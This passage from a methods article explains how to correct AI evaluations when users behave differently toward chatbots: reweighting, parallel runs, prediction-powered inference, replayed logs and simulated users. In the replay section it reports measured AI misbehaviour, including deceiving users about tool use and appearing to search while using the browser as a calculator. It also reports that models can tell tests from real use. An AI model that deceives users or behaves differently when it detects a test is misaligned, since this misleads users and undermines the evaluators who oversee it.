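| Reweighting old cases | Conversations with the AI | The same message still means the same thing | New outcomes differ from the forecast |
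| Linking through a parallel run | Conversations with the AI and with people, at the same time | The two groups are alike and the gap between their scores is stable | The gap differs between groups of people or between runs |
| Checking a sample | Conversations with the AI, some of which people judge | The checked conversations are typical of the rest | An automatic scorer passes a different share of the checked ones |
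| Recalibrating | Conversations with the AI and what happened afterwards | People with known outcomes are typical of the rest | Predicted success rates stop matching actual ones |

### Reweighting old cases

Old cases can stand in for new ones if the analyst changes how much each one counts. Kinds of message that have become more common get more weight, and kinds that have become rarer get less. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits the method to work by Shimodaira in 2000. The weight of a message x is:

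w(x) = p_AI(x) / p_human(x)

Here p_AI(x) is the share of messages like x in conversations with the AI, and p_human(x) is their share in the old conversations.

In the triage example, 80% of urgent patients mention a warning sign to a doctor and 70% mention it to an AI. An old report that mentions the sign therefore gets a weight of 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875, and one that leaves it out gets 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. The rule caught 760 of the 800 urgent reports that mentioned the sign and 40 of the 200 that didn't, so the corrected sensitivity is:

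(760 × 0.875 + 40 × 1.5) / 1,000 = 72.5%

This matches the rule's true sensitivity with the AI. The weights describe only urgent patients, so the clinic still has to diagnose a sample of the patients who talked to the AI. Other evaluations may not need this step. For example, a company estimating how often its chatbot will understand customers can reweight all its old messages without labelling any new ones.

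Real messages differ in many ways at once, so analysts usually estimate the weights with a classifier that predicts the probability c that a message was written to an AI rather than a human. If they train it on equal numbers of both, the message's weight is c / (1 − c). Of 1,000 urgent reports to doctors, 800 mention the sign, and of 1,000 to the AI, 700 do. An accurate classifier would give a report that mentions the sign a probability of 700 / 1,500, so the weight would be (700 / 1,500) / (800 / 1,500), which is again 0.875.

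The classifier has to give accurate probabilities, not just guess right most of the time. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that weights from a good enough classifier are suitable for correcting the scores, provided the analyst caps the largest ones.

### When there are too few similar old cases

Reweighting can't correct for messages whose p_human is zero, because they have no counterpart in the old records. Suppose 10% of urgent patients answer a chatbot with a bare "yes" or "no", which nobody did with a doctor. If the corrected sensitivity for the other 90% is 72.5%, the overall sensitivity could be anywhere from about 65%, if the rule catches none of the bare answers, to about 75%, if it catches them all. The classifier can help find such messages, because it will give them a probability close to 1 of having been written to an AI.

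Rare counterparts are also a problem. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted cases would give the same precision as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the triage example, 1,000 old reports have an effective sample size of about 941, so weighting them loses little precision. But suppose only 10 of 1,000 old reports were a single line long, while about half of the new ones are. Each of the 10 gets a weight of about 50 and each of the others about 0.5. The effective sample size drops to 39, and one unusual case among the 10 could change the result considerably.

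*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes clipping, which caps the largest weights, as one way to make such averages more stable. A cap of 10 would raise the effective sample size to about 284, but single-line reports would then count for only 17% of the total, even though they make up half of the new reports.

Basing the weights on fewer features is often a better remedy. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) found that this can increase the effective sample size. For example, if a triage rule doesn't depend on greetings, the weights should leave them out. But leaving out a feature that does affect the verdict would bias the result.

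### When the same words mean something else

Reweighting changes how much each kind of message counts but not what the message means. An invented example shows how reweighting can fail. An employer asks applicants whether they have a skill, and half of them have it. When a human asks, 90% of the skilled applicants and 10% of the unskilled claim to have it. When an AI asks, the figures are 95% and 40%.

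| Per 1,000 applicants (invented) | Told to a human | Told to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled applicants who claim the skill | 450 | 475 |
| Unskilled applicants who claim it | 50 | 200 |
| All who claim it | 500 | 675 |
| Share of claims that are true | 90% | 70% |

The example exaggerates a real tendency. Lakhiwal and colleagues found that applicants embellished more for an AI when nobody had explained how it worked.

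If the employer reweights its old cases to match the new share of claims, it will still treat each claim as 90% likely to be true. It will then estimate that 64% of applicants have the skill (0.675 × 0.90 + 0.325 × 0.10), although only half do.

The employer can't detect the mistake from the interviews alone, because the number of claims might have risen for a different reason. If applicants were as honest as before but 72% of them had the skill, the share claiming it would also be 67.5%, and about 96% of the claims would be true. To find out how often a claim made to the AI is true, the employer needs new outcomes, such as the results of a practical test.

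### Linking the old and new scores

In a parallel run, an organisation uses the old and new methods at the same time on comparable people, measures the gap between the results and adjusts for it. It doesn't need to know any outcomes, but it has to keep paying for the old method during the run.

The UK Skills and Employment Survey began in 1986 with face-to-face interviews. In 2024 the researchers did a parallel run, also conducting the survey online, and found 14% of people dissatisfied with their jobs face to face and 23% online. O'Connor (2026), in *هل يبوح الناس للذكاء الاصطناعي بما لا يقولونه للبشر؟*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times column, gives the face-to-face figure for 2012 as 17%. If the researchers had moved the survey entirely online, dissatisfaction would seem to have risen by six percentage points since 2012, whereas the face-to-face interviews suggest that it fell by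 three.

The analyst can link the two series by adjusting the odds of being dissatisfied. These were 0.163 face to face and 0.299 online, so the analyst multiplies later online odds by 0.163 / 0.299, or 0.545. An online figure of 25% then becomes about 15%, and 8% becomes about 5%. Subtracting the nine-point gap is simpler, but while it turns 25% into 16%, it turns 8% into −1%, which is impossible. A single parallel run can't show which method of linking is right, so results far from 23% need a new run.

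Butt, Jessop and colleagues (2025) describe their parallel run in *Skills and Employment Survey 2024*, comparing 2,824 face-to-face interviews with 1,892 from the online survey. With samples of that size, chance alone makes a nine-point gap uncertain by at least two points either way, and that uncertainty carries over to every linked figure.

Across 312 questions, the answers differed by an average of 3.5 percentage points. Butt and colleagues had identified questions on which people might want to look good or sound positive. For 81% of these, the online answers were less flattering, as social desirability bias would predict.

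Part of the gap may still come from differences between the two samples. The interviewers visited randomly chosen addresses, while the online sample came from a standing panel whose members had already taken part in another survey. Adjusting for age, occupation, working hours and other characteristics only reduced the share of questions with a notable difference from 75% to 74%, but the adjustment can't account for unmeasured characteristics. Notable differences also appeared in 49% of the questions where the researchers had predicted that the interview method would have no effect. Either their predictions missed some effects or the samples differed in other ways.

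Since the online survey had no interviewer, a survey firm shouldn't use the nine-point gap to correct interviews by an AI. It needs to run its own human and AI interviews in parallel, preferably with people randomly assigned to one or the other.

Such a run would partly expose the problem in the skill example. Random assignment would make the two groups about equally skilled. If half of each group has the skill and 67.5% claim it to the AI, at most 74% of those claims (50 / 67.5) can be true. The employer would learn that the old figure of 90% no longer holds, but not how many skilled applicants had not claimed the skill.

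### Checking a sample of the new conversations

Many organisations use an automatic scorer, often a language model, to judge thousands of conversations, and have people check only a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine the two. They use the checked conversations to estimate the scorer's average error, then subtract it from the scorer's result for the rest:

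corrected rate = scorer's rate on unchecked conversations − (scorer's rate on checked ones − people's rate on checked ones)

Suppose a scorer passes 82% of 10,000 conversations with a new chatbot. People check another 200 conversations and pass 70% of them, while the scorer passes 80% of the same 200. The scorer's pass rate is therefore about 10 points too high, and the corrected rate is 82 − (80 − 70) = 72%.

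The 95% interval around this figure is:

± 1.96 × √(variance of the scorer's errors / n + variance of the scorer's verdicts / N)

Here n is the number of checked conversations and N the number of unchecked ones. Suppose that, among the 200 checked conversations, the scorer passed 26 that people failed and failed 6 that people passed. The interval around the combined estimate is then 5.4 points either way. If the company used only the 200 human verdicts, its estimate would be 70%, give or take 6.4 points. People would have to check about 275 conversations to match the combined estimate's precision without the scorer.

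In six applications, from counting spiral galaxies to analysing health insurance, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 15% to 60% fewer human labels to reach a statistically significant result. A separate study, *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), confirmed that the method's confidence intervals contain the true value as often as they should.

A poor scorer can make the corrected rate less precise than the human verdicts alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a factor λ that controls how much the scorer contributes:

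corrected rate = people's rate + λ × (scorer's rate on unchecked conversations − scorer's rate on checked ones)

With λ = 0, the result is the 70% from people, and with λ = 1 it is 72%. The most precise result here, 71.4%, comes from a λ of about 0.7.

A simpler calculation gives almost the same answer. People passed 134 of the 160 conversations that the scorer passed (84%) and 6 of the 40 that it failed (15%). The scorer passed 82% of the unchecked conversations and failed 18%, and weighting the two shares by these percentages also gives 71.4%. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting in a similarly simple way, by using the scores to help organise the sample that people check. Any further correction should improve the result enough to justify the extra work.

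All these calculations require the checked conversations to be a random sample of the new ones. If staff check only conversations that look odd, they will measure the scorer's error on those rather than on all the new conversations. A large gap between the scorer's pass rates on checked and unchecked conversations is a warning sign that the sample isn't random, but the two-point gap here could easily be chance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method also require the organisation to fix its sampling plan in advance. Staff therefore shouldn't choose what to check next based on what they have already found.

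#### Reusing old checks

Checking conversations is expensive, so an organisation may want to reuse old checks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that prediction-powered inference can then give a wrong estimate. Suppose only 50% of the chatbot's conversations deserve to pass a year later. The scorer still passes 134 of every 140 good conversations and 26 of every 60 bad ones, so it passes 69.5% overall. Subtracting last year's error of 10 points gives about 60%, which is too high because the scorer now mistakenly passes more bad conversations.

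Lee and colleagues instead use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the scorer's pass rate, q₁ is the share of good conversations it passes (134 / 140, or 0.957), and q₀ is the share of bad ones it fails (34 / 60, or 0.567). The result is 0.262 / 0.524, or 50%, which is correct.

The formula is less precise, however. In the original example it gives 74%, plus or minus about 8 points, which is a wider interval than the human verdicts alone give. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real data when they tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. None of the models gave a more precise result than the human votes alone would have, though one did on an easier benchmark.

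The formula also works only if q₀ and q₁ stay the same. This is doubtful when the old checks come from conversations between people and the new conversations are with an AI. In the skill example, if we treat a claim as the "score", the formula wrongly estimates that 72% of applicants have the skill.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the error can be when checks are reused across models. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and two other models judged the answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' uncorrected verdicts put it about 12 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with one shared set of checks, Gemma 3 was 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other. The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's, and the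 shared correction did not account for this. With separate checks for each model and the same formula, Gemma 3 was still 0.2 or 6.6 points behind, depending on the judge, and the intervals were too wide to be useful. Only the λ method from *PPI++*, also with separate checks, put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

A company comparing a chatbot with human staff could make the same mistake if it checked the scorer only on the staff's conversations. It should check some of the chatbot's conversations too.

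### Recalibrating with new outcomes

Recalibrating an evaluation means re-estimating what each score predicts, using outcomes for people who talked to the AI. In the skill example, the employer could give a practical test to a random sample of applicants. It would then lower its estimate of the chance that someone who claims the skill has it from 90% to 70%, and its estimate for someone who doesn't claim it from 10% to 8%. Testing 50 people who claimed the skill would give an estimate of about 70%, plus or minus 13 points, which is enough to reject the old 90%. Testing 200 would narrow the margin to about 6 points.

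With numerical scores, the employer can group applicants by score and count how many in each group succeed. If it has few outcomes, it can shift all its predictions up or down together to match the overall success rate. This won't help if high and low scorers have become more alike, because the predictions will still be too far apart.

As with depression screening, the sample has to include people with low scores. The employer should also keep comparing predictions with later results. If only half of the people with a predicted 70% chance of success actually succeed, the recalibration is no longer accurate.

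Recalibration doesn't restore information that the answers have lost. With 500 jobs and 1,000 applicants, the employer used to get 450 skilled workers by hiring everyone who claimed the skill. Now 675 applicants claim it, and if the employer fills the jobs at random from that group, it can expect about 352 skilled workers. Recalibration makes that forecast accurate, but hiring more skilled people requires a better question or test.

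### Checking subgroups and reporting uncertainty

A correction can be right on average but wrong for every group. Suppose that 150 of the 200 checked conversations were with native speakers and 50 were with people using a second language. If the scorer overstates the pass rate by 5 points for the first group and 25 points for the second, its average error is still 10 points. Subtracting 10 points from both groups' pass rates leaves the rate 5 points too low for native speakers and 15 points too high for the others.

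Such differences are plausible. O'Connor describes small trials of AI interviewers by Nesta, a British innovation agency. People who were suspicious of AI tended to give brief answers, while others found it less judgmental. People who could use a language other than English said much more than they had in face-to-face interviews.

With only 50 checked conversations, the estimated error for the smaller group could be off by about 14 points either way. The company could instead check 100 conversations from each group and calculate the overall rate by weighting each group's results by its share of all conversations. It should choose the groups before looking at the results, because with enough groups some will differ by chance.

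Fiedler recommends stating whether a result is corrected, where the checks came from and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. The report should also give the scorer's error rates, q₀ and q₁, with their own intervals. If their sum is close to 1, the scorer passes good and bad conversations almost equally often, and its corrected results deserve little confidence.

An interval accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that the method's assumption is wrong. The analyst can show how much the assumption matters by recalculating the result under different ones. In the skill example, without new outcomes, the estimated share of claims that are true is 90% if claims are as reliable as before, and 96% if applicants are as honest as before but more of them are skilled. The true share is 70%, which is outside that range, so an employer that can't test any applicants should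 say that it doesn't know how reliable the claims are.

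## Rebuilding the test with new conversations or simulated users

When correcting the scores isn't enough, the owner of an evaluation needs new test material. The four main sources are live tests with real users, replayed logs of an AI's earlier conversations, human transcripts rewritten to look like messages to an AI, and simulated users. The costs and speeds in the table are rough.

| Material | Cost | Speed | Typical failure |
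|---|---|---|---|
| Live tests | High, and customers suffer the AI's mistakes | Days or weeks per version | Too few conversations to detect small differences or rare errors |
| Replayed logs | Low per conversation, but the AI must already be in use | Hours | People's messages answer the old system |
| Rewritten transcripts | Low | Hours | The style changes but the content doesn't |
| Simulated users | Low per conversation, after some engineering | Minutes | Users are too helpful, so the AI looks better than it is |

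### Live tests with real users

A live test uses the real service's customers, label and replies. Companies usually run one as an A/B test, which randomly sends some customers to the new version and the rest to the current one.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tests at Nubank, a bank that uses chatbots to support customers in Brazil. In the first, a new chatbot for managing bank cards replaced one that handled only card deliveries. Across about 27,800 conversations, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 4.9 percentage points (95% interval 4.1 to 5.7). Satisfaction rose by 36.7 points on a scale from −100 to 100, but this result is based on only about 2,000 survey answers, so it may mostly reflect the kind of customer who fills in surveys.

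Small improvements take a long time to detect. By the usual formula, a company would need about 8,900 conversations per version to detect a rise in its success rate from 64% to 66%. With 1,000 conversations a day split between two versions, that takes about 18 days. If the new version is worse, thousands of customers will have used it by then.

### Replayed logs

A company whose AI is already in use has records of how people talk to it. To test a new version, the company can cut off a recorded conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new version write the next reply.

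This method is weak because the recorded user was answering the old system. Suppose the old chatbot asked whether a card was lost or late, and the customer wrote "late". A new version might have asked for the delivery address first, but in the replay it would still receive "late" as the answer. The replay also has to stop after one new reply, because the customer's next recorded message responds to what the old chatbot said. It can therefore show whether a single reply is good, but not whether the new version would have solved the problem. Li and colleagues' test on recorded dialogues had the same limitation, though the recorded answers came from a human instead of an old chatbot.

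The largest published example is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It used replays to estimate how often a new model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving users about its use of tools, and compared these estimates with the actual rates after release.

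When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts also covers, the replays were right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. For GPT-5.4, however, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well as the replays on average. The replays' worst miss was on how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

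Williams and colleagues also measured how much the older model's replies affected the results. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2 and others held with GPT-5.4 itself. The rates of misbehaviour differed between the two sets by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Most of the 21-fold error came from differences between the test set-up and the live product.

This is reassuring for a company moving from one version of a chatbot to the next. It is weaker evidence about a move from human staff to an AI, where the label and the replies both change much more. The graders also judged only the final reply, so they could not detect problems that build up as the user and the new model respond to each other.

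Replays also look more like real use than invented tests do, which is an advantage because AI systems may behave differently when they recognise a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of live conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

Replies that depend on looking up outside information, such as a customer's balance, are harder to replay. Williams and colleagues had a second model invent the results of such look-ups in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the second model had only basic information, another model mistook the invented version for the real one 11.6% of the time. Giving the second model the original session, the code and a database of past look-ups raised the share to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

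A company without its own logs can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI suggests that public logs may miss current failures because people who volunteer their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, and because the way people use AI has changed since 2023 and 2024. The OpenAI logs used in the study were selective too, since they left out business customers, chats with attachments and people who had not allowed the company to use their data.

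Replays also rarely contain the worst cases. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million, so OpenAI still considers targeted tests better for rare but severe risks.

### Rewritten human transcripts

An organisation with no logs of AI conversations can rewrite its transcripts of human conversations in the style people use with chatbots. Zhang and Yu tried this after finding that customers wrote more politely and grammatically to human agents than to chatbots, and with a 1.4% richer vocabulary.

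They had a language model score each message sent to a human agent on these three qualities, from 1 to 5. The model then wrote a terse version, aiming one point lower on each quality, and a formal version, aiming one point higher. It had to keep the meaning and add nothing. In their example, a polite request for help with a trip becomes "paris next month. flights hotels?"

Zhang and Yu then trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, to recognise what a customer wants. They trained each version on a different set of these messages and tested it on the real messages to chatbots.

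| Training messages | Accuracy relative to training on the originals |
|---|---|
| Terse rewrites only | −2.6% |
| Formal rewrites only | −1.8% |
| Originals and both kinds of rewrite | +2.9% |

They also tried the opposite, training on the originals and rewriting customers' chatbot messages at run time to resemble messages to human agents. Accuracy fell by 1.9%, perhaps because the rewriting removed details that showed what the customer wanted.

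Surprisingly, the terse rewrites did worst, even though they were meant to resemble messages to chatbots. Zhang and Yu think the rewrites covered too narrow a range of styles. The rewrites may also have exaggerated the style. Going by the published figures, real messages to chatbots scored about 13% lower than messages to people for politeness, 5% lower for grammar and 1% lower for vocabulary. The terse rewrites scored 19%, 16% and 13% lower.

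The gain from mixing styles is also uncertain. The mixed set contained three times as many messages, so the model may have improved because it had more training rather than more variety. Zhang and Yu could not release their private data, and they report only relative changes. If the initial accuracy was 80%, a gain of 2.9% would be 2.3 percentage points, or about 31 of the 1,357 test messages. They mark only this gain as statistically significant and tested only one small model.

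The study used rewrites to train a system, not to test one, but its results suggest that a test made only of terse rewrites could be harder than real use. Rewriting also can't reproduce what people leave out when they talk to an AI. A patient might tell a doctor, but not an AI, when their pain began, and a rewrite that keeps the meaning of the original would still include it. Rewritten transcripts are best for the narrower task of checking whether a system's answer changes between the original and terse versions of the same message.

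### How simulated users differ from real ones

Simulated users avoid the main problem with replays because they respond to the new system's replies. Each receives a goal, such as returning an air purifier, but it may not write what a real customer would.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this on τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks in which an AI agent serves a simulated customer. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared these people with 31 simulators given the same tasks and agent, GPT-5.2. The table shows the results for one simulator, GPT-4o.

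| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

One participant typed only a name and postcode when asked for them. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number.

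Other comparisons found similar differences. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated customers used politeness markers such as "please" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for real customers. Simulated customers also asked questions about twice as often (18.8% of turns against 9.8%).

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones about trips, recipes, gifts and learning a skill. People more often worked through a problem step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The two groups had different sets of tasks and partly different AI assistants, which may explain some of the difference.

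*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real chatbot conversations from 16 subject areas with simulators' attempts at the same tasks. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while simulators that worked from written instructions produced between 309 and 2,102. The simulators' messages also included more details about their supposed lives and praised the chatbot much more often.

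In some settings, evaluators should expect real users to volunteer less information. Reis and colleagues found that people wrote shorter and less useful symptom reports for an AI. A simulated patient who volunteers every symptom hides this problem, so a chatbot that never asks follow-up questions will do well in the test even though it will do badly in the clinic.

### The effect on measured success

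The agent in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study completed 63.6% of tasks with real people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A company relying on the most favourable simulator would have expected its agent to fail 22% of customers, but the agent failed 36% of the real people who tried it.

The true gap could be larger, because the researchers kept only conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had followed the instructions and played the role properly. That may have removed some of the confused or careless customers a real service has to deal with. But the automatic check of success was strict. People judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check.

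Four simulators trained to behave like people gave lower success rates than real people did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. A test's owner therefore can't assume that a simulator always overstates the system's success rate.

Seshadri and colleagues show that an agent's measured success rate also depends on the choice of simulator. On 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent, success ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% across four simulators. A company that changed its simulator between two tests could mistake this difference for an improvement in its chatbot.

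They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with a simulator averaged 50%. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of the American participants' attempts, which should be compared with that 50% rather than with the 67% to 76% above.

The gap is small on average but larger within some groups of tasks. On tasks where the simulator never succeeded, people succeeded 30.8% of the time, and on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time, people succeeded 39.0% of the time. Chance explains part of this, because the researchers grouped the tasks using only five simulated runs of each. A task with a true success rate of 20% with the simulator would fail all five runs about a third of the time.

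The simulator also represented some groups better than others. The success rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English, close to the simulated 50%, but 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% for the first group and 33.4% for the second, although the second rate comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were small and not statistically significant.

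The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and the user alone for 40.0%. In the conversations with people, they blamed the agent alone for 24.5% and the user alone for 62.2%. Developers who worked only from the simulated failures would spend too little time improving how the agent helps customers who misunderstand or forget something.

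### Attempts to make simulators more realistic

The simplest remedy is to tell the simulator to behave more like a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the simulator's success rates also moved further from the human ones.

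They summarise each simulator's realism in an index from 0 to 100. It averages six scores: four for behaviour, one for success rates and one for how simulators rate the agent. For each behaviour, the similarity between a simulator's rate M and the human rate H is:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For polite wording, GPT-4o scored 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an overall index of 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other averaged 92.7. The new instructions lowered GPT-5-mini's index from 70.9 to 64.6.

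In a May 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues compared simulated users with real ones. UserLM-8b, a small model trained on real users' messages from WildChat, came closest to real users on most measures, including how often they gave praise or criticism. But in conversations about job applications, it didn't mention the former colleagues and clients that real users bring up. Many of the test conversations also came from WildChat, so the model may have been trained on them.

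UserLM-8b did much worse on Zhou, Sun and colleagues' customer service tasks, where its index was 62.0, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Training on real messages may therefore help only when they resemble the conversations being tested.

The second paper, Mehri, Laban and colleagues' *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), compared 24 simulators with WildChat users on coding and writing tasks. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters, then compared the share of real users in each cluster with the share of simulated users. Identical shares across all clusters would give a score of 0.

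| Users compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 combined | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b combined | 0.251 | 0.401 |

Mehri and colleagues combined two simulators by randomly choosing one of them for each conversation. This helped slightly when the two behaved differently, because each supplied some behaviour the other lacked, but not when they were similar. Even the best combination remained far from real users, and a simple classifier could tell any single simulator's behaviour from real users' at least 90.9% of the time. The published scores are larger than the paper's formula allows, given its other two measures of the gap between simulated and real users, so they are better for ranking simulators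 than for judging the size of that gap.

### Using a simulator only for screening

A simulator that gets the success rate wrong may still show which of two versions is better. Nubank accepted a simulator for this purpose. Alcobaça and colleagues compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of the card delivery chatbot. The simulated customers wrote far too much. Only 22.4% of them wrote 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89.0% of real customers.

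An automatic scorer nevertheless ranked the same versions best and worst in both sets, but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, which could easily arise by chance with only four versions, so the result is encouraging but weak. A simpler simulator, without the first one's detailed plans for each customer, ranked the best version worst.

Nubank then used the simulator to choose among versions of its new chatbot before any customer saw them. The simulator could run 100 conversations in under ten minutes. Five versions of the new chatbot took 22 days, or 4.4 days each, compared with 21.2 days for each version of the old one. The simulator may not explain all of the speedup, because the developers could also build on their earlier work.

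The live tests don't fully validate the screening either. The first compared the new chatbot with the old one, which handled fewer kinds of request, not with the versions the simulator had rejected, so nobody knows whether one of those would have done better with customers. A company can find out by occasionally including a rejected version in a live test, provided it is safe.

*CARE* (2026) describes a similar sequence for another customer service agent. Each new version goes through the same set of simulated cases, then an inspection of the resulting conversations, and then a live comparison with the current version. If the simulated cases varied between versions, one version might score higher only because it got easier customers.

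### A procedure for accepting a simulator

Before relying on a simulator, the owner of an evaluation can check it against a sample of real users in five steps:

1. Decide what the simulator is for and how much error is tolerable. Choosing which versions deserve a live test requires the right ranking. Reporting a success rate requires the right rate.
2. Collect real conversations with the AI on a random selection of tasks, with easy and hard ones from each subject area. Use some of the conversations to improve the simulator, and keep others, from different people, for the check.
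3. Run the simulator on the same tasks with the same versions of the AI. Compare the behaviour that the evaluation depends on, such as whether users give their order number without being asked. Compare two groups of real users as well, to see how much difference is normal.
4. Compare the verdicts. Check the success rate, the ranking of at least two versions and the reasons for failure, and ask the real users whether their problem was solved.
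5. Repeat the comparisons for each important group of users, such as older people or those writing in a second language. Choose the groups beforehand.

If the real success rate is about 64%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes about 350 real conversations, and measuring it to within 10 points takes about 90. Each group that the owner wants to check separately needs as many.

An invented example shows why the groups matter. A bank tests two versions of a chatbot on samples large enough to make the effect of chance negligible. Three-quarters of its customers write in their first language.

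| Problems solved (invented) | Simulated users | All real users | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 78% | 65% | 72% | 44% |
| Version B | 72% | 62% | 64% | 56% |

The simulator picks the right version overall, but the success rates it produces are 10 to 13 points too high. It also picks the wrong version for people writing in a second language. The bank could use it to screen versions for first-language customers, but should test any version with real second-language customers before choosing one for them.

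If the bank needs a success rate, it can correct the simulated one with the method Angelopoulos and colleagues developed for automatic scorers. Suppose the bank runs the simulator on 1,000 tasks and has real people attempt a random 200 of them. The simulator succeeds on 75% of those 200 and the people on 64%, so the simulated rate is about 11 points too high. If the simulator succeeds on 76% of the other 800 tasks, the corrected rate is 76 − 11 = 65%. As with a poor scorer, the correction doesn't improve precision if the simulator and the people tend to succeed on different tasks.

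## Repeating the check as people and systems adapt

A correction describes how people talked to one version of an AI during one period. It can go out of date when applicants learn which answers score well, customers get used to chatbots, or the company installs a new model. A change of model alone made Wuttke and colleagues' interviews far too long.

### How people's habits with chatbots change

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* followed users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over time and also examined the WildChat collection. Individual users changed little. Their messages to Copilot became 6–10% more complex, and they completed at most 2% more of their tasks. Copilot users as a group changed more, often toward the habits of the most active users. But people who later became very active had behaved differently from early on, so the group probably changed mainly because its mix of users changed.

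An evaluation's owner can easily mistake such a change for learning. Suppose occasional users write 20 words per message and regular users write 40. If regular users send a quarter of the messages at launch and half of them a year later, the average rises from 25 words to 30 even though nobody writes differently. The owner can tell the two apart by comparing early and late messages from the same people. If only the mix of users has changed, the owner may be able to reweight the old cases and keep using them.

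Habits also carry over between systems. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) analysed about 140,000 conversations that some 8,000 users had with chatbots. As users gained experience, their requests and phrasing converged, and the paper concludes that users bring strong expectations about phrasing to new systems. A clinic's patients may therefore write to its chatbot the way they already write to ChatGPT.

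Neither study involved people whose answers decided whether they got a job. Applicants who fail and can try again have more reason to change what they say.

### Nesta's AI interviews

Nesta's trials of AI interviewers span several years. *Can AI drive Innovation in Qualitative Research?* (Bleines, Stengel and Lai, 2024) describes nearly 200 interviews that Nesta's chatbots completed in a few weeks. According to O'Connor, people gave the early interviewers short, thin answers, and some asked ChatGPT for the "right" ones. Results have since improved, and people can now reply with voice notes, but those who distrust AI still tend to give short answers.

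This doesn't show that people grew used to being interviewed by AI. Nesta's *Testing AI-powered interviewers with vulnerable groups* reports that in earlier projects the AI gave short, superficial replies when its instructions were imprecise, and that it handled vague or confrontational answers poorly. A better interviewer would draw out more even from people who were no more used to AI interviews than before. Valli's comparison of spoken and typed interviews suggests that voice notes alone could also make answers much longer.

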